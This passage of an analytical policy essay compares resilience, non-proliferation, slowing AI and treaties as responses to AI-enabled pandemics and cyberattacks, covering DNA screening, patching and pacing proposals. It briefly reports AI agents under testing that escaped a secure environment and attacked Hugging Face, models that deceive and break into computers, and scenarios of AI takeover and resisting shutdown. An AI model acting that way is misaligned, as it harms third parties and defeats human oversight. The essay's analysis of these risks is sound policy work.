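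Even a vaccine ready in a hundred days depends on other measures to slow the disease, because a hundred days allows 20 rounds of infection at five days each. With a reproduction number of 3, a single case would in theory lead to 3.5 billion new cases in the twentieth round, so the vaccine would come too late for most people. If masks and cleaner air had cut the reproduction number to 1.26, the twentieth round would produce only about a hundred new cases for each original one.

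### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Preventing anyone from obtaining the pathogen would be better still. Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA online, and the same services could supply parts of a dangerous virus. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that his company and others compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

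In the years after scientists built a poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, private companies developed software to screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. The checks remained voluntary. Gammack complains that a supplier saves money by skipping them and may win the order that a careful competitor turned down.

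An open letter of 3 June 2026, covered in the biotechnology magazine GEN (*Open Letter*, 2026), called for compulsory screening in the United States. Its signatories included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Their companies would bear little of the cost, which falls mostly on DNA suppliers.

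On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and its close relative RNA). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of the genetic code), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

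The policy also applies to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that approved screening software has not authorized. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the software and try to trick the suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to watch what their staff buy.

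The policy's largest gap is that it does not bind privately funded laboratories or individuals. California has partly filled this gap with a law that its governor approved on 30 September. The law bars companies from making or selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the state unless they follow a federal screening framework and publicly declare that they do (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026). This applies whoever the customer is. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each day of a violation.

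The California law refers only to the September 2024 version of the framework, and later federal versions don't apply unless the legislature amends the law. The White House replaced that framework five weeks after the governor signed the law. California therefore covers private buyers under the old rules, while the new federal rules cover grant holders across the country. A private buyer in another state may face no compulsory check.

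The same is true of many buyers abroad. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA-synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards without a treaty, to sell to American customers. That is plausible for large exporters, but a terrorist would look for a small supplier that doesn't care about the American market.

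There are technical gaps as well. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt's warning that someone could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, although many older ones are in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back but doesn't require it. Gammack adds that AI could redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the databases.

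Even supporters of screening accept that it won't be enough. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the aims of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen their orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad and colleagues concede that screening gene-length orders is no longer sufficient on its own, because there are new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces.

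Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen their orders and that 90 per cent of those suppliers recognize a dangerous one. A supplier picked at random would then stop a dangerous order 72 per cent of the time. Someone who tried three suppliers would have a 63 per cent chance of getting the DNA from at least one of them (1 − 0.72³), but there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one recognized the order (1 − 0.28³). If that supplier calls the police quickly, the buyer may never get to use what the others sold him.

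Screening is therefore better at detecting dangerous buyers than at stopping them, and requiring suppliers to report suspicious orders may do more good than requiring them to refuse those orders. Monrad and colleagues want better ways to pass these reports to the police. They also want to keep secret which suppliers are careless, because the calculation assumes that the buyer can't tell.

### The trial with laboratory novices

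Screening is more urgent if AI has already removed the other obstacles to making a weapon. The Decoder reports that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. That is task skill, in the terms used for premise 1, but it doesn't mean an amateur with a chatbot could carry out the procedures.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether access to language models helped novices do biological work in a real laboratory. Independent judges assessed the results, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI. They describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind.

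The help seems to have made little difference. "Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?", a follow-up by RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, examines a 2025 laboratory study by the group Active Site that appears to be the same trial. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the researchers read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice.

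If the novices failed partly because of bad advice, and not only because they lacked practical skill, they may do better with models that make fewer mistakes. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is good evidence that those models could not turn an amateur into a bioweapons maker. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, and no evidence about what AI can do for a trained biologist.

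### What preparedness costs

In 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, estimated that countries could reach an "acceptable" level of preparedness for $1 to $2 per person per year. The board also warned that a disease like the 1918 flu could kill 50 to 80 million people, according to a summary of its report *A World at Risk*. The World Bank's *Pandemic Preparedness Financing* gives a similar average of $1.69 for most countries, based on gaps that inspectors found in their health systems.

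A year later the board had raised its estimate to $5 per person, according to the World Economic Forum's *5 urgent actions to stop future pandemics crushing the global economy* (2020). By then the world had spent $11 trillion responding to COVID-19. For 8 billion people, $5 each comes to $40 billion a year. If a pandemic that costs $11 trillion happens once a century, the average cost is $110 billion a year. The spending would then pay for itself if it prevented a little over a third of that cost, even without counting deaths.

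However, the 2019 figures are for basic capacities such as laboratories and trained staff. They do not include filters for every school or respirators for every essential worker, and they were not calculated with AI-designed diseases in mind. People who quote "a dollar or two" as the price of safety from engineered pandemics are therefore misusing the figure.

Money was probably not the main obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor count at least 11 high-level panels since the 2009 flu pandemic, and quote the finding that governments never carried out most of the panels' recommendations. Before COVID-19, the board's own chairs similarly complained of a "cycle of panic and neglect", in a foreword that Altinget's *World at risk of pandemics, warns global monitoring board* quotes. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what experts said was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the underlying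 reason is that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation.

The new American screening policy is already facing the same difficulty. The White House issued it 15 months after the deadline in the president's order, and NIST's duties depend on "the availability of funding". 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts NIST will get the money in time. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

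Supporters are right that these measures would help however AI develops. But the measures would have helped before AI too, and governments mostly ignored them, which is a serious weakness in the case for resilience. The International AI Safety Report describes current resilience efforts as uneven, which seems too favorable for pandemics and cyberattacks.

### Stopping and surviving a cyberattack

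Narayanan and Kapoor think the world is even less prepared for a catastrophic cyberattack than for a pandemic. It is unprepared even though defences are known.

Most attackers get into computers through a flaw in software or by deceiving someone. A *patch*, an update that removes a flaw, protects only the computers it is installed on. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later a malicious program called WannaCry used that flaw to lock computers around the world, including those of British hospitals that had not installed the patch. Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw, by comparing the old and new versions of the software. A model can do this much faster than a person can, so AI makes delays in installing patches more dangerous.

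Faster patching increases the risk that a faulty update will cause widespread outages. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded thousands of flights. A company can reduce this risk by updating a few machines first and waiting a few hours before updating the rest, which is usually worth the delay even if attackers are quick.

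Many of the worst software flaws come from mistakes in how a program handles a computer's memory. Some newer programming languages make most of these mistakes impossible, which leaves fewer flaws to patch. But the world runs on decades of older code. AI could help by rewriting it in these languages, if people can check that the new version does the same job.

Separating networks limits what an intruder can reach. A waterworks might let its office computers read the pressure in the pipes but not change it, so that an intruder who got in through a fraudulent email to the accounts department could not cause a flood. Separation is inconvenient, and companies tend to add connections over the years until little separation remains. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of an environment that was supposed to be secure, so separation that exists only on paper gives very little protection.

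Backups let people recover when other defences have failed, but only if an intruder can't destroy the backups too. In 2017, the NotPetya malware took down most of the shipping company Maersk's network. Maersk could rebuild partly because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected the only copy of an essential directory that survived. Companies should deliberately keep a copy disconnected and practise restoring it.

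The last measure, early access, is specific to AI. If a developer finds that a new model is very good at discovering software flaws, it can give the model to the people who maintain important software before releasing it to everyone else. They can then find and fix flaws before criminals can use the model to find them. This works only if the maintainers have enough staff. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who may not have time to fix all the flaws the model finds.

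### Cascading failures and uninsurable losses

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets have kept the losses from everyday attacks manageable, because a shop that loses too much money to fraud buys better security. They worry about rare attacks that cause much larger losses, especially *cascading failures*, in which one failure leads to others. For example, a power cut can stop mobile phones from working, and engineers may need those phones to restore the power.

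Five years ago, Arvind Narayanan was already teaching students at Princeton that such failures could take down essentially the whole internet for a long time, with consequences that might alter civilization. He and Kapoor therefore take seriously Amodei's claim that swarms of AI agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet". They find the wording somewhat exaggerated but say the possibility deserves study, and they criticize security experts for showing so little interest in it.

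Insurance normally gives companies a reason to prepare, because careless companies pay higher premiums, but it works badly for cascading failures. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing £1 million this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about £100 million and will rarely pay much more than £130 million. Suppose instead that all 10,000 companies rely on the same cloud service, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance that it fails. The expected loss is still £100 million, but the insurer will either pay nothing or owe £10 billion, which it probably doesn't have.

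Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has said that cyber losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb, and since 2022 it has not covered severe attacks backed by a state. Someone else, probably taxpayers, will have to bear those losses. Companies also have too little reason to prevent attacks, since a firm with poor security pays for its own repairs but not for the damage to everyone connected to it. So markets alone are unlikely to produce enough protection against the worst cyberattacks, and governments may have to require it.

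### The adaptation buffer

All these defences take time to put in place. The *adaptation buffer* is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. A company that controls the leading model can refuse dangerous requests and ban suspicious users. Once a similar model is free to download, a criminal can avoid these controls by running it on his own computer and removing its safeguards.

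Suppose open models trail the frontier by about four months. The table compares that buffer with the time some defences need.

| Defence | Time needed | Number of four-month buffers |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patch on a well-run network | Days or weeks | Less than 1 |
| Vaccine, under the 100-day goal | 100 days | Less than 1 |
| First fully tested COVID-19 vaccine | About 11 months | Nearly 3 |
| Phasing in the US screening policy | 340 days | Nearly 3 |
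| US screening policy, from presidential order to full force | 29 months | About 7 |

The order was issued in May 2025, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US government page from ASPR. The last row runs from then to October 2027. If AI made bioweapons much easier to build during that period, open models with the same ability could be available two years before the rules were fully in force.

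Patching looks much better in a well-run network, but other networks can leave many computers vulnerable for months. If a million computers are vulnerable and owners patch half of the remaining ones each month, 62,500 will still be vulnerable after four months. Some hospital scanners and factory controllers will stay vulnerable for years because their manufacturers no longer provide updates.

The comparison with vaccines also makes the defenders' position look better than it is. They can't make a vaccine until they know which disease it is for, so a warning that AI can now help design viruses doesn't give them a four-month head start. They would do better to use the buffer for measures that work against many diseases, such as respirators, air filters and disease surveillance.

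A buffer could also be shorter than four months, or not exist, if someone stole a leading model or its safeguards failed. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was still testing, so the public had no buffer. But officials can start work before the buffer begins. With a four-month buffer, a defence that takes 11 months will be ready in time if work starts seven months before the capability appears. That requires only a rough forecast, and progress on many tests has been regular enough to make one.

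### Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

ChinaTalk argues that biology is unusually bad for defenders, because a system that works 99.9 per cent of the time can still fail catastrophically if one competent person finds the gap. The risk depends on the number of attempts. Such a system would have about a 1 per cent chance of failing at least once in ten independent attempts, and about a 63 per cent chance in a thousand. Serious attempts at biological terrorism have been rare, so a good but imperfect barrier is still very valuable, but it would be much less valuable if AI greatly increased the number of people able to try.

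Hackers make far more attempts than that, and many succeed. But most successful attacks do limited damage, and the victims recover. Backups and separated networks therefore matter relatively more in computing, while prevention matters relatively more in biology, where one successful attack can spread around the world.

Defenders of software have some advantages. They can examine their own code before releasing it, and a patch costs almost nothing to copy, whereas each dose of vaccine protects one person and someone has to inject it. If AI becomes good enough to find nearly all the flaws in a program, a careful developer could remove them before any attacker saw the program. In the long run, better AI may therefore favour defence in computing. The years before that look more dangerous, particularly for small hospitals and water companies that can't afford security staff. Their weakness also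 endangers better-protected organizations that depend on them.

A biological attacker chooses the disease and the time, and the human immune system can't be updated remotely like software. But the attacker needs materials and equipment as well as a design, and air filters work even against airborne diseases that don't exist yet. Most human attackers also have a reason to hold back, since a contagious disease could kill their own families. An AI attacker wouldn't have that reason because it can't catch the disease, but it might still need people to keep its power stations running.

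## Resilience compared with restricting or slowing AI

Air filters and disconnected backups protect people whoever the attacker is, but they take years to install. In the meantime, governments can limit who obtains powerful AI (non-proliferation), slow the development of more capable systems, or fund alignment research.

| Response | What it assumes | Harms it reduces most | How it can fail | Main cost |
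|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Enough people and institutions will survive a shock to recover from it | Epidemics, hacking, fraud, breakdowns | Governments don't pay for it, or the harm is too large to absorb | Public money, spent long before any visible benefit |
| Non-proliferation | Governments can watch a few developers, and others can't easily catch up | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states | Theft, smuggling, cheaper training | Concentrated power, less competition, less outside research |
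| Slowing development | Rivals will slow down too, and someone will use the time well | Loss of control, and attacks that defenders aren't ready for | Rivals carry on, or everyone wastes the time | Later cures and slower economic growth |
| Alignment research | Training can reliably produce the goals that developers intend | AI takeover, accidents | Methods that work on weak systems fail on strong ones, or the user has bad intentions | Scarce researchers, and perhaps faster progress |

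Hardly anyone wants only resilience or only restrictions on AI. But a government can't always combine them, because some ways of restricting AI make a society less resilient.

### The case against non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, want governments to reject non-proliferation policies altogether. These policies include export controls on chips, licences to build powerful AI, and bans on *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run.

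Advocates of resilience doubt that rules to restrict or slow AI would work for long. Many organizations have already published their code, data and training methods, and a state can easily afford to train a leading model. Criminals can ignore licences. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres, which would require increasingly draconian powers.

They also think the rules would do damage while they lasted. With fewer companies making models, more customers would depend on the same one, and a flaw in that model would expose them all. In the 2000s, malicious programs spread quickly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the access needed to study safety. And a government that relied on keeping AI away from its enemies might neglect its other defences and be unprepared when somebody stole a model.

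Whether concentration is dangerous depends on the kind of failure. Suppose ten companies each have a model, and each model independently has a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous fault this year. If hospitals are split equally among the ten models, there is practically no chance that they all lose their systems at once. If they all use the same model, the chance is 5 per cent, so variety is safer. But if the fault is that a model escapes and can take over the world by itself, the risk is 5 per cent with one model and about 40 per cent with ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore works for failures that do more damage when they happen together, but it reverses when a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe.

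Their argument also applies to some restrictions better than others. They object to a whole "mindset" of central control, in which a developer might let a chatbot read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. They point out that such safeguards give AI more access and independence, which would help a machine seeking power. This is a good objection to those safeguards, but it doesn't apply to a ban on exporting chips, which gives no AI system access to anything.

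### Harms that nobody can absorb

Nobody can recover from extinction, so defences against it have to be ready beforehand, and they may not be. A restriction on AI that lasts only two years could still be worthwhile if it gives factories time to make respirators and software maintainers time to fix their code.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to this view. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties, alliances and export controls probably all helped, but so did the difficulty of enriching uranium. AI models are harder to contain because a thief can copy one in hours without moving any physical material. The comparison therefore supports controls on chips, which are physical objects that few factories can make, more than controls on models.

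Anthropic argues for chip controls by imagining a future in which American policymakers leave loopholes in the rules. Chinese companies use American computing power to catch up, and authoritarian governments then set the norms for AI and use it for automated repression. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in holding back its rivals. Its scenario also concerns which country leads in AI, and the leading country can still lose control of its own systems.

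Narayanan and Kapoor reply that bioterrorism is no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online. They prefer controls on dangerous materials, which work whether the terrorist used a chatbot or a library. Their position was reasonable for the models of mid-2025, which gave laboratory novices little help. It is harder to defend for later models, which, unlike a web page, can examine a failed experiment and explain what went wrong. The controls also have gaps, since a private buyer of synthetic DNA may still face no compulsory check in much of the world.

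### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case because they help build resilience but make AI harder to contain. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Academics can study how the models work, small companies can compete with large ones, and defenders can search their own software for flaws without asking a supplier's permission. But a criminal can remove a model's safeguards and use it unmonitored, and the developer can't recall it.

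In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others supported a letter that presented openness as the path to safety, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, in which chief executive Dario Amodei warned about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments. He also said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models.

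Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course is hard to follow here, because a government can change course only for future models. If it learns in March that a model released in January helps people make weapons, a new rule will not remove the copies people already have.

One compromise is to decide whether to restrict each model based on how much danger it adds. Researchers call this added danger *marginal risk*, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that policy bodies have found the concept useful. If a new open model helps a hacker no more than the models he already has, there is little reason to block it. If it would give thousands of people a new ability to make a virus, waiting until defences are ready would do much less harm than releasing it too soon. However, ten releases in a row might each add only a little danger to the one before and together add a great deal. Regulators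 would therefore need to compare each model with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor.

### Faster defence and dangerous knowledge

Buterin proposes a middle course between stopping AI and letting all technology advance as fast as it can, which he calls *d/acc*. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defence, though also for decentralization and democracy. In 2023 he argued that societies should speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, rather than those that help them attack or control one another. His examples include vaccines, cleaner air, secure software and tools for checking information. He prefers defences that don't need a central authority, because an authority strong enough to protect everyone could also oppress them.

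This is much the same programme as resilience, with more emphasis on invention. An advantage is that people can start without permission from the US or Chinese government. But markets tend to underpay for protection, as they do with cyber insurance, and inventors can't always tell whether they are making a defensive or an offensive technology. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help either attackers or defenders, depending on who runs it first.

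In January 2025 Buterin proposed a fallback in case defence wasn't enough, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new permission every week, signed by several international bodies. The permission would cover either every chip or none, so no government could use the system to switch off only its rivals' chips. The proposal addresses part of Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power, but governments would have to agree to it in advance and manufacturers would have to redesign their chips.

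The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025; "ASI" is artificial superintelligence) that alignment research doesn't make these measures unnecessary, because a machine can do exactly what its users want and still be dangerous. A deeper understanding of nature has repeatedly given people more destructive power, as nuclear physics did. A very capable AI would deepen that understanding much faster, and some of what it found might be "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple ways to kill huge numbers of people. Its developer could train it to refuse to provide them, but someone else could build a similar system that didn't refuse. Nielsen adds that alignment makes AI more attractive to customers, and so helps to pay for the next, more powerful version.

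Nobody knows whether such recipes exist. Making a nuclear bomb required an industrial plant as well as an idea, and other terrible weapons may be just as hard to make. An aligned AI could also help people design defences. But Nielsen's point holds even if only one cheap recipe exists, because then the good behaviour of most AI systems would not protect us. It is a good argument against relying on alignment alone, and it supports both resilience and restriction.

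### The proposals to pace AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published Pacing the Frontier, a statement warning that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 names the next day and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement.

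The employees asked the US government to help develop the means of slowing AI down, because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Such an option is easier to support than a slowdown, because people who disagree about the danger can agree to develop it before they agree on how fast AI should advance. Even so, The Next Web reported that Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival companies' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day his own chief scientist signed the request.

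By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps:

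- Outside evaluators work inside each company with the same sort of access as employees, and check whether it keeps its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Governments would have to help with the second step because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing on how fast to improve their products. Companies could keep training models throughout, as long as they took enough time to make the models safe.

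Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time. He writes that studying alignment in that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers now have something to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The time would also be useful to people outside AI. For example, it could let the American rules on synthetic DNA come into force before the next generation of models.

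Slowing down doesn't work if only the leaders do it. Open models were only a few months behind, so a year's delay that everyone else ignored would wipe out the lead. Amodei's answer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, includes keeping advanced chips from China, guarding models against theft, and stopping rivals from training their models on the answers of American ones. His version of slowing down therefore depends on non-proliferation, because a company needs a lead of more than a year to spend a year on safety and stay in front.

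### A ban by treaty

Many people think pacing is far too weak. In a later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi complains that Amodei asserts that companies can make AI safe without explaining why he believes it. Amodei had promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Zvi asks how it would find out. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every country joined it. That is the right question, because fear of China is a reason to refuse only a pause that China doesn't join.

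The Future of Life Institute's open letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the letter. Krueger, Yudkowsky and Soares also want an international ban.

The case for a treaty starts from the claim that one uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger people everywhere, so a ban in one country would protect nobody. Each government also fears that its rivals will build one first, and only a ban that binds all of them removes that fear. Finally, inspectors could count chips, because training a leading model takes a great many specialized ones. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should have more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

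Yudkowsky and Soares's low threshold shows how demanding a lasting ban would be. The computing power needed to match GPT-2 has halved about every nine months. If the same were true of a dangerous system, developers would need only about 1/250 as much computing power after six years (eight halvings), and inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore restrict research as well as hardware, since new methods reduce the computing power needed for training. This would slow the reduction, but it would also mean policing what scientists publish, which is close to the draconian future that Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

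A treaty makes the most sense to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to be uncontrollable and alignment will take decades. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent could still want governments to prepare a treaty and its inspections, in case new evidence suggests the danger is greater.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China did not sign a treaty. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper speaks for the Chinese government, but its complaint has some basis because the plan includes keeping chips from China. The two governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026)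 welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

In September several companies voluntarily signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocates steps similar to Amodei's first one. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to do the same. But Zvi says the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators need to see how a company trains its models to confirm that it has slowed down.

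Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The Democrats had won both houses in November but faced a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main proposals. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". It would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

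Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had by then introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Among other criteria, the bill defines superintelligence by the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Current AI already does the first to some extent, and OpenAI's agents did the second in July. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban could cover existing models. If a system had to meet all of them, a developer could comply by building one that reliably shuts down when told to, which would be a good result.

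The American government had gone furthest with non-proliferation, but it had both loosened and tightened its controls. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. On 16 November it issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in other countries. Members of both parties were trying to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill.

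States had done more than Congress. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Connecticut followed with a broad AI law in 2026. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding certain obligations. In November its co-author Lori Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force. The technology industry continued to ask for one national standard.

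### Measures that combine and measures that conflict

Incident reporting, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection are useful under almost any view of AI. Suppose a company's agent breaks into another company's database. If the company reports this promptly, other firms learn which flaw to fix, alignment researchers learn what sort of training produced the behaviour, and regulators have a reason to delay the next model. If the company hides the incident, an outside evaluator may notice it. If the evaluator doesn't have access, an employee may speak up, provided she won't lose her job for it.

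Narayanan and Kapoor count incident reporting and whistleblower protection among their "no regret" policies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, combined published safety plans, incident reports and protection for employees in one bill, which he withdrew earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce.

These measures improve restrictions as well as resilience. An official who can suspend a model only when danger is "imminent" needs early warning, and someone who has read 50 incident reports can write a narrower rule than someone who has read only newspapers. But reports are easy to write badly. Zvi says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy as its real one. Auditors need the power to reject a document that technically complies with the law but contains nothing useful.

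Other measures conflict with each other. Releasing models openly makes it harder to contain a dangerous one later. Tighter chip controls may give American companies time to be careful, but they also give China a reason to distrust a proposal that both countries slow down. Locking up a model protects it from theft but also keeps independent researchers from studying it. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is unlikely to work in such cases, because one side wants to concentrate control over AI and the other wants to spread it.

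That is too pessimistic about some of them. A developer that gives defenders early access to a model spreads the benefit without making the model available to everyone. It can also let outside researchers study the model on the developer's secure computers. A government can restrict the few most capable systems and leave the rest alone. These arrangements won't satisfy someone who thinks even one superintelligence kept under tight security is too dangerous, but that person disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about premise 2, not about how to design regulation.

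### Whether warnings of extinction help

Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology, think that warnings of extinction make good policy harder to achieve, though they understand the temptation to issue them. Few people pay attention to ordinary warnings. In Gallup's polls, only about half a per cent of Americans name AI or computers as the country's most important problem. The summer's hacks produced a few headlines, far fewer than Coxon's resignation did. People who had spent years asking for better security could reasonably conclude that only warnings of extinction get attention.

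The midterm elections suggest that AI had become a bigger issue by November. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't contradict Gallup, because far more people call a subject important when a pollster mentions it than bring it up themselves. The poll also combined AI with data centres, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Voters worried about their electricity bills would have given the same answer as voters worried about extinction.

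The effect of the warnings is also unclear. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) says that Coxon's claims prompted Amodei and other executives to call for a slowdown. But the employees' letter came six weeks before Coxon resigned, and in his essay Amodei gives faster progress and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons. Coxon may have affected the timing of the executives' calls more than their content.

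Warnings also provoke opposition. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of attacks on former employees and others who had spoken out, and argues that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying it. Many of the attackers said the warnings were a plot by AI companies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Alexander is right about the history, but the suspicion still does political damage, most of all when the warning comes from an executive who wants a law. Industry would have fought regulation anyway. Leading the Future, a campaign group that backs candidates who oppose regulation, already existed in 2025.

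A few people may react to predictions of extinction with violence. Transformer reports that in April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. PauseAI, an activist group whose public chat server he had used, condemned the attack. One crime isn't enough evidence that the warnings do more harm than good. The possibility of another is a reason to avoid claiming more certainty than the evidence allows, though it doesn't justify hiding a real danger.

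The more important complaint is that fear of extinction leads politicians to the wrong remedies. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that AI brings real risks but argues that the necessary measures are usually less sweeping and more readily available than people who predict catastrophe suppose. The proposals before Congress only partly support the complaint. Most of them regulate AI companies, but some would help local governments and private operators protect power and water supplies from hackers, and the White House issued its DNA-screening policy two months after Coxon resigned. Fear of extinction had not kept these measures off the agenda. If the new Congress slows AI companies and gives nothing to hospitals and waterworks, Narayanan and Kapoor will have much better evidence for their complaint.
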